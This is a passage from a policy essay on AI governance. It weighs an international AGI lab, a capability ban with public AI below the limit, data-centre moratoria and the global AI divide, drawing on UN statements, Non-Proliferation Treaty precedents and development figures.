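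A voting rule only works while the host country obeys it, and half the data centres would be in the United States. Forethought would therefore give every founder's leaders a switch to shut the data centres down, and would split the encrypted weights so that nobody could read them without six founders' cooperation. It adds the condition "if technically feasible", which is needed because chips have to decrypt a model to run it. Brundage notes that the parts of a chip that best resist theft cannot hold a full-size model. Until engineers solve this, a government that sent soldiers into a data centre might be able to take a working copy.

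Forethought also proposes funding training runs three to ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt, accepting earlier AGI in exchange for more control over it. Anyone who thinks nobody can yet control AGI will consider this a bad trade.

The nearest precedent is the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 proposal by the United States for an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. China might object to Forethought's plan for a similar reason, since the Americans would start with most of the votes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that rivals could instead raise their contributions in small steps, each matching the other. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on safety might succeed even if more ambitious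 plans fail.

### A limit, with public AI below it

A simpler combination would ban everyone from building AI above some level of capability and let public bodies provide useful AI below it. Nobody would have to run a world laboratory, and most of what people want from public AI, such as translation or help with official forms, doesn't require a system close to superintelligence. This combination would still need a workable definition of the limit and a treaty with inspections to make it hold across borders.

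The limit would have to bind the state as well, because a ban that exempted the military would leave the technology with the people best placed to use it for war or repression. The summary by Sanders and Casar says that "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence. American courts usually presume that the word "person" in a law does not include the government, and it is unclear how they would read "entity". Legislators who want to stop the Pentagon from building a superintelligence should say so explicitly.

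The government would also need to keep its AI builders separate from its inspectors. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split the two jobs because critics thought the commission favored promotion over regulation. Sanders and Casar's proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would face the same conflict if Congress later asked it to run public models too.

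Public data centres would need their own inspectors. One of the planned European gigafactories could reach the threshold for the Sanders-Casar pause in about three days. A public body that rents out computing time would have to know what its users were training. If it published its models, it would also have to expect others to train them further, so the law should count the operations already used to train a model as well as the new ones.

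The limit itself would be hard to hold constant. If it were a fixed cap on computing power, public models would keep improving under it as methods improved. This would be good for public AI until it reached abilities that the ban was meant to prevent. Regulators would then have to lower the cap, and a government that had promised ever better public AI would have to stop improving it.

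## Who would gain and who would lose around the world?

A limit on AI, or a promise of public AI below that limit, would apply to a world where access to the technology is already very unequal. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) counts only 32 countries with data centres designed for AI. Africa and Latin America together have 3 percent of the world's AI computing power but more than a quarter of its people. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports newer figures from a UN scientific panel, released in July 2026. The United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, China had about 15 percent, and all other countries shared the remaining 10 percent. New construction is not closing the gap, since about three-quarters of the data-centre capacity that companies were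 building in September 2025 was also in the United States.

AI use is spread much more evenly around the world than AI ownership. In the second half of 2025, 24.7 percent of working-age people in the Global North used AI tools, compared with 14.1 percent in the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), a ratio of 1.75. The United States has well over a hundred times as much computing power per person as Africa and Latin America, although the two sets of computing figures do not cover quite the same machines.

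The difference arises because anyone with an internet connection can use a model that runs in another country. That access is convenient but precarious. When American export controls made Anthropic suspend two models, a hospital abroad that relied on one of them could have done nothing about it. About 2.2 billion people are not online, and Brookings reports that only 9 percent of people aged 15 to 24 across 15 African countries have basic computer skills.

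*Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) suggests judging AI policy by who receives the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards and who gains the capacity to build things. Bans and public AI each do well on some of these criteria and badly on others.

### Would a ban hold poorer countries back?

Critics of a ban say it would preserve the lead of the countries that already have advanced AI, and deny everyone else the medicine, teaching and growth that better AI could bring. Forecasts of that growth are shaky. Brookings says AI could generate $1.2 trillion for Africa's economy by 2030, or about 6 percent of its GDP, but these figures are inconsistent. Africa produces roughly $3 trillion a year, so 6 percent would be $180 billion. The larger number seems to come from a 2017 forecast by the consultancy PwC for a region that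 also included Oceania and parts of Asia.

Effoduh and colleagues cite an analysis in which AI adds $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with about $1.7 trillion going to developing countries other than China. These countries have about 5.5 billion people, so the gain is about $310 each, compared with about $5,200 each for the other 2.7 billion. A ban that cancelled all of this would narrow the gap between the two groups by nearly $4,900 per person, but it would also leave each person in the poorer group $310 worse off. That is more than three months' income for someone who lives on $3 a day. Someone who cares about poverty should not accept that trade, though someone who cares mainly about inequality might.

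A ban on superintelligence alone would not cancel these gains, because these forecasts are mostly about businesses and governments using ordinary AI. It would cancel or delay only the benefits that require superintelligence, such as the cures Bostrom hopes for. Poor and sick people would gain from those cures only if they could get them. Doctors knew by 1996 that drug combinations could control HIV, but at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 of the more than four million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed such drugs were taking them. A superintelligence might make cures so cheap that this would not happen again. If it did not, much of the early benefit would go to people who already live longest.

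The equity case for a ban extends the argument about consent to people outside the United States and China. If superintelligence killed everyone, Nigerians would die along with Californians, but Nigerians cannot vote for the officials who regulate OpenAI, and very few own shares in it.

The argument gives less support to the bans now proposed, which would give poorer countries little more say. Congress would vote on the Sanders-Casar bill, and the United States and China would at first control the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Nigeria's own government is also unconvinced of the danger. Its vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the UN in September, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). A government can misjudge its people's interests, but campaigners who want to protect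 people without a voice should at least consider what those people's representatives say.

How much a ban would cost poorer countries depends mostly on what it covers.

| What the ban covers | What poorer countries keep | What they lose | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence only | Present tools, and the chance to build their own | Cures and growth that only superintelligence could bring | People who are already old or ill |
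| Large training runs | Existing models, while their owners still offer them | The chance to train large models themselves | Countries with good engineers but no frontier model |
| New data centres in the United States | Existing services, probably at higher prices | Cheaper computing, and perhaps the right to buy American chips | Users who cannot outbid rich companies |

The charge that restrictions would preserve the current leaders' advantage is most accurate for a limit on training. Under the draft treaty, Indian engineers could not lawfully train a model like the one China's DeepSeek released in 2024, while American companies could keep selling models trained with about 100 times as much computation as the limit allows. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly recognises as nuclear powers only the states that had tested a bomb before 1967.

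Drafters could make a limit on training fairer in two ways. They could set it near the present frontier so that other countries could catch up, but more developers would then have models that can help with AI research, which the treaty is meant to prevent. Or they could keep the strict limit and require the owners of existing models to serve every member country at cost. That would be safer and would share the benefits, but it would not give anyone new capacity. I expect India would object, given its stated view that each nation has a right to develop its own models.

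### Who carries the cost of a data centre?

Of these proposals, a halt to building data centres is the least related to superintelligence, but it would affect equality most immediately. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls a moratorium "a terrible idea". It argues that a moratorium would probably concentrate wealth further, which its supporters want to prevent, and would raise problems of global justice.

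If demand for computing keeps growing and supply does not, prices rise. The owners of existing data centres earn more, and the customers with the least money drop out first. A moratorium in the United States would stop most of the world's current construction, so a university in Nairobi that rents computing time would probably pay more. The data-centre bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would make matters worse for Kenya's government, because its export clause would stop American companies from selling AI chips to countries without similar laws.

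Without such a clause, companies could build elsewhere. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026), a free-market argument against moratoria, says a data centre forbidden in one place moves to another and takes its investment and tax base with it. Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, expects technology companies to look to Latin America for "a more pliant environment". If both are right, an American moratorium would send some poorer countries both the investment and the problems that made Americans object to data centres.

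Data centres in Quilicura, on the edge of Santiago in Chile, including one of Google's, have already drawn cooling water from local wetlands and affected the whole ecosystem, according to Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*. In Brazil, data centres compete with farms for water. Electricity can be an even bigger problem where it is scarce. A 100-megawatt data centre running constantly uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, enough for about 4.4 million Kenyans if the average Kenyan uses about 200 kilowatt-hours.

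A country can gain from hosting a data centre if it bargains well. Kenya gets about 90 percent of its electricity from renewable sources and uses this to attract cloud companies. Effoduh and colleagues suggest that a company could pay for a solar plant that powers both the data centre and the neighbouring town. But a town needs information to bargain, and researchers who studied sites in Chile, Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands and the United States said on the podcast Computer Says Maybe that the biggest problem they found was the lack of data about data centres.

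American communities have similar complaints. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* points out that one new data centre can raise electricity bills for all of a utility's customers. Developers who met opposition in Memphis moved a project across the state line, so AI Now wants a federal halt instead of many local ones. The same reasoning would favour a worldwide halt over an American one, but nobody has proposed a workable plan for a worldwide halt.

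Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) defends a moratorium as leverage. Working-class communities have few ways to influence AI companies, but they can refuse them land and electricity. This is the best argument for a moratorium, and it holds even if the halt is short. But it is about power within the United States. If Americans used the leverage to win lower bills and a share of the profits, people in Nairobi would get nothing after paying higher prices during the halt.

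ZNetwork's *Is the AI Industry Reformable?* disagrees with both sides. It calls data centres "neocolonial inequality machines", more because of who owns the wealth they produce than because of the water and power they use. On that view, moving a data centre from Virginia to Chile changes very little if an American company still owns it.

A moratorium limited to districts with strained power or water supplies would address the communities' complaints while doing much less harm to everyone else. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) adds that a pause is useful only if officials use it to gather data and make companies more open.

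### The nuclear bargain

A treaty can also compensate countries for what they give up. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

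Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have partly kept the promise of access to nuclear technology. The agency runs projects in about 150 countries, including radiotherapy for cancer. In the 1990s it helped Zanzibar eliminate the tsetse fly, which infects cattle with a deadly disease, by releasing males sterilized with radiation. But the fund behind these projects had only about €90 million a year in the early 2020s, or about €600,000 per country. States contribute to this fund voluntarily, but they must pay dues for inspections. Few poorer countries obtained nuclear power, and Africa still has only one working plant, near Cape Town, though the high price of reactors explains this better than any broken promise.

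In 1974 India, which had never joined the treaty, tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming a group to restrict nuclear sales. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which was still outside the treaty but then received much of the trade that other countries had joined to get. The nuclear powers have a mixed record on disarmament. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five recognised nuclear powers has disarmed.

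An AI treaty could offer its members the best permitted models at cost, a reserved share of the registered chips, and training for engineers and inspectors. The draft by Scher and colleagues already lets members buy AI chips from each other, but this does little for governments that cannot afford them. Providing access to models would cost far less than providing reactors. Serving 500 million people in poorer countries would cost $6 billion a year, at the $12 per user assumed in earlier examples. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend that much on equipment every three or four days in 2026.

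The history of nuclear agreements suggests two conditions for such a treaty. Contributions to the shared service should be compulsory, like the dues for inspections, so that rich members cannot keep the restrictions without funding the service. The treaty should also provide access to models on supervised servers instead of handing over the weights, because a country could retrain the weights for a forbidden purpose, much as India used a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes to make plutonium for a nuclear test. Regional centres in cities such as Nairobi and São Paulo could run the servers under inspection, which would make it harder for the United States or China to switch the service off.

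Most poor countries would have little bargaining power over a ban on AI development. They could not build frontier AI if they tried, so the United States and China would not have to offer them much for a promise not to. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, needed the signatures of countries such as Sweden and Switzerland, which had seriously considered building a bomb. Poor countries would still have some leverage, because a company that wanted to evade the ban could put its chips in a country that had not joined it.

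Some African governments also hope to use their minerals to bargain. At the UN, the Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, linked its minerals to AI infrastructure. But most cobalt goes into batteries, not chips, and according to Global Voices' *The AI divide*, Nigeria, Angola and Gabon struggled to get good terms even for their oil.

### Could public AI reach beyond rich countries?

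National programmes mostly help the countries that can pay for them. Saudi Arabia's public investment fund has allocated more than $40 billion to AI, which is more than almost any African government could afford. UNDP's *Silicon states* warns that a race to build "sovereign" AI could leave poorer countries further behind, and recommends collaboration instead. A German public model may do a great deal for equality within Germany without helping people in Malawi, unless its developers publish it and someone pays to run it there.

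**Shared computing.** South Africa's publicly owned Centre for High Performance Computing gives researchers across southern Africa time on its machines. This lets countries without enough work for their own supercomputer share one. Nearby machines also help because internet connections to Europe can be slow, and breaks in undersea cables have cut off parts of West Africa. But Sangbu Kim of the World Bank doubts that hardware should come first. He argued at a panel in New Delhi in February that a data centre in Africa cannot stay in business without clear uses for it, according to Digital Watch's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure* (2026).

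The moderator, who builds data centres, asked the panel how they would spend $500 million on wider access to AI. None of them put a large data centre first. Kim chose practical uses, and Saurabh Garg, a senior Indian official, chose skills and specialised models that need less power. Sanjay Jain of the Gates Foundation wanted digital identity systems and health records. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, would have divided the money among open models, training and local projects.

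Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, but Kim said that less than 2 percent of the world's datasets represent sub-Saharan Africa. InkubaLM, a small South African model, covers Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiXhosa and isiZulu and can do many tasks on local devices. Masakhane began as a group of volunteers who trained translation systems on Bible translations by Jehovah's Witnesses, which were among the few texts available in many African languages. It credits data contributors as co-authors of its research. Regional projects like these cost little and serve people whom companies neglect, so they are probably the best use of a small public budget. They will not produce a model that can write software or do science as well as the leading ones.

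At the New Delhi panel, Yann LeCun proposed federated learning, a more ambitious way to share work. Each region trains a copy of a model on its own data, which never leaves the region, and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. A coordinator combines the changes from all the regions and sends everyone the improved model, and the process repeats. LeCun expects such a model to eventually surpass the companies' models, because it could learn from archives that no company can obtain.

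No one has shown that federated learning works at the scale he has in mind, and every region would need enough chips to train its copy. It could also make a treaty harder to enforce. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would rely partly on slow connections between chips to prevent large training runs, but federated learning is designed to work over such connections.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked governments and companies for $3 billion for a Global Fund on AI. That would be about 42 cents for each person in the Global South, so the fund's managers would have to choose where to spend it.

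| How to spend $3 billion | What it would buy |
|---|---|
| Access to a good model at $12 per user | One year for 250 million people |
| Chips at $31,000 each | About 97,000, with nothing left for buildings or electricity |
| Training runs like that of Switzerland's Apertus, at $12–18 million | Between about 170 and 250 |

A few dozen regional models and a few years of access for schools and clinics look like better value than one large data centre, particularly since chips go out of date quickly. But that choice would leave poorer countries using other people's computers, a dependence many of their governments want to escape.

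### What the UN has set up

The UN has so far created forums to discuss AI and a scientific panel to study it, but no fund. The panel has 40 members from all of the UN's regions. It concluded that the AI divide comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as from unequal access to it. The panel made no recommendations because its co-chairs thought doing so would politicise its evidence.

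The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that all 193 member states could take part and 163 sent delegations. The co-chairs noted growing agreement that countries need "capacity, not access alone", as quoted in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Tanner and colleagues report that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

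In more than 1,500 written submissions made before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments would have to sign any treaty on superintelligence, and a draft containing only restrictions would leave out their top priority.

The proposed Global Fund is the obvious way to meet that demand, but it had not been created by July, when the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, called for it. In September the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, was still calling for a fund. Guterres said in Shanghai in July that without international cooperation, AI could widen global inequality (Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026)). So far, the governments and companies that could pay for such cooperation have been much more willing to attend meetings about it than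 to fund it.

### Rival offers from Beijing and Washington

China has made the most prominent offer to share AI. At the same conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping put "openness and shared benefit" first among four principles for governing AI, Common Dreams reported. The others were security under human control, learning among civilisations, and solidarity through multilateral governance. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement there to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based in Shanghai.

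China's offer has some substance. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, and a country that has downloaded one can keep it even if relations with Beijing worsen. But China also has strong interests in being generous. Foreign developers who build on Chinese models are more likely to buy Chinese cloud services and chips later. An organisation in Shanghai would give China more influence over technical standards and more support at the UN. China also wants American restrictions on chip sales to seem unjust to the whole developing world, not only to China.

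Giving models away also costs the second-placed country less than it would cost the leader. A company that is behind can win users this way, while the leader would lose revenue from a product that people already pay for. Chinese developers may give away less if they take the lead, so developing countries have good reason to download the models available now rather than count on free releases continuing indefinitely.

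The United States offers other countries a place in a supply chain through its Pax Silica initiative, launched in December 2025. The initiative coordinates supplies of chips, AI and minerals among 24 signatories, which now include Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. It planned three grants of between $1 million and $50 million for a system to speed up shipments, starting with Panama's ports. Membership may bring investment, but it will not by itself give a Panamanian school access to AI.

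Many African governments also remember how Washington has handled their access to AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into tiers for buying advanced chips and put most of Africa in a tier with limited access. The Trump administration replaced the tiers with separate deals for each government. Global Voices doubts that this is an improvement, because countries with little bargaining power do worst when they negotiate alone.

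A country can combine American and Chinese technology, for example by running Chinese open models on American chips. Singapore has based its language models on several countries' work. Countries would have less freedom to do this if Washington or Beijing made exclusive loyalty a condition of access.

### What governments and researchers ask for

The speeches at the UN in September 2026 show how much developing countries disagree about AI. Jahangir and Hendrix collected the statements in the table.

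| Government | In its own words | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" | A slowdown that does not let a few countries or companies control access |
| Nigeria | AI could "transform healthcare, education, agriculture" | Less emphasis on risk |
| DR Congo | "The digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide" | A capacity-building fund |
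| South Africa | "Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules" | A voice, and more processing of minerals in Africa |
| Barbados | Rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape" | A say for small states |
| Bangladesh | Fears "tomorrow's artificial intelligence divide" | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access |
| India | "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" | National models and partnerships with the Global South |
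| Argentina | Regulators would have "the power to limit what everyone else can create" | No regulation in advance, and tax incentives |

None of these governments asked for a ban on superintelligence. Pakistan came closest to supporting restraint. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said the country takes seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, and the drafters of a slowdown could meet the condition he set, for instance by guaranteeing access to existing models. Nigeria and Argentina both resisted precaution, Nigeria because it wants the state to use AI for development and Argentina because its president, Javier Milei, wants the state not to interfere.

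Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked for a UN convention on AI. South Korea, which is rich and has its own AI industry, proposed a global hub to ensure that "no country or individual is excluded" from AI's basic benefits. Both proposals could accommodate a ban on superintelligence, but neither included one.

Researchers from these regions are often more critical of the companies than their governments are. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, who is working on AI strategy with the African Union, warned of "colonial AI" in Democracy Now!'s interview *Colonial AI* (2026). He compared AI today to colonial control of resources, knowledge and terms of exchange. Chair told the New Delhi panel that people in South Africa mostly hear about AI as a threat to their jobs, which makes them afraid of it. Even a cheap public AI service from abroad would not necessarily address either concern.

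Effoduh and colleagues regard bridging the AI divide as a legal duty rather than charity. They base this on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which commits its members to international cooperation and recognises everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress. The argument is harder to use against the United States than against China, which has ratified the covenant. The United States, which has about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, signed it in 1977 but never ratified it.

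The most detailed list of requests is South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Besides the Global Fund, the organisation asks for:

- national control over training data, with a fair share of the benefits from its use;
- partnerships to build skills, including among developing countries;
- mandatory sharing of knowledge and technology;
- open-source AI that people can adapt to local languages and cultures;
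- rules that work together across borders without being identical;
- a real part in setting standards and safety tests.

Some of these requests conflict. If every country treats its data as a sovereign resource, developers of open models will have less data to train on, and speakers of small languages will lose the most. A Māori community in New Zealand has knowingly accepted that loss. Brookings reports that its members declined to join projects for underrepresented languages because they did not trust technology companies with indigenous knowledge, and that they are setting up their own rules for its use. Federated learning might let such groups contribute data without giving up control of it, but only if they trusted whoever ran the shared model.

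The South Centre's list would also be hard to combine with a strict limit on training. Mandatory technology transfer would spread the knowledge that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to contain, and open-source AI would put capable models beyond anyone's control. A ban on superintelligence alone would conflict with much less of the list. Developing countries could still have the fund, the skills and the smaller open models, and could still help set safety tests. They would give up a technology that hardly any of them could build.
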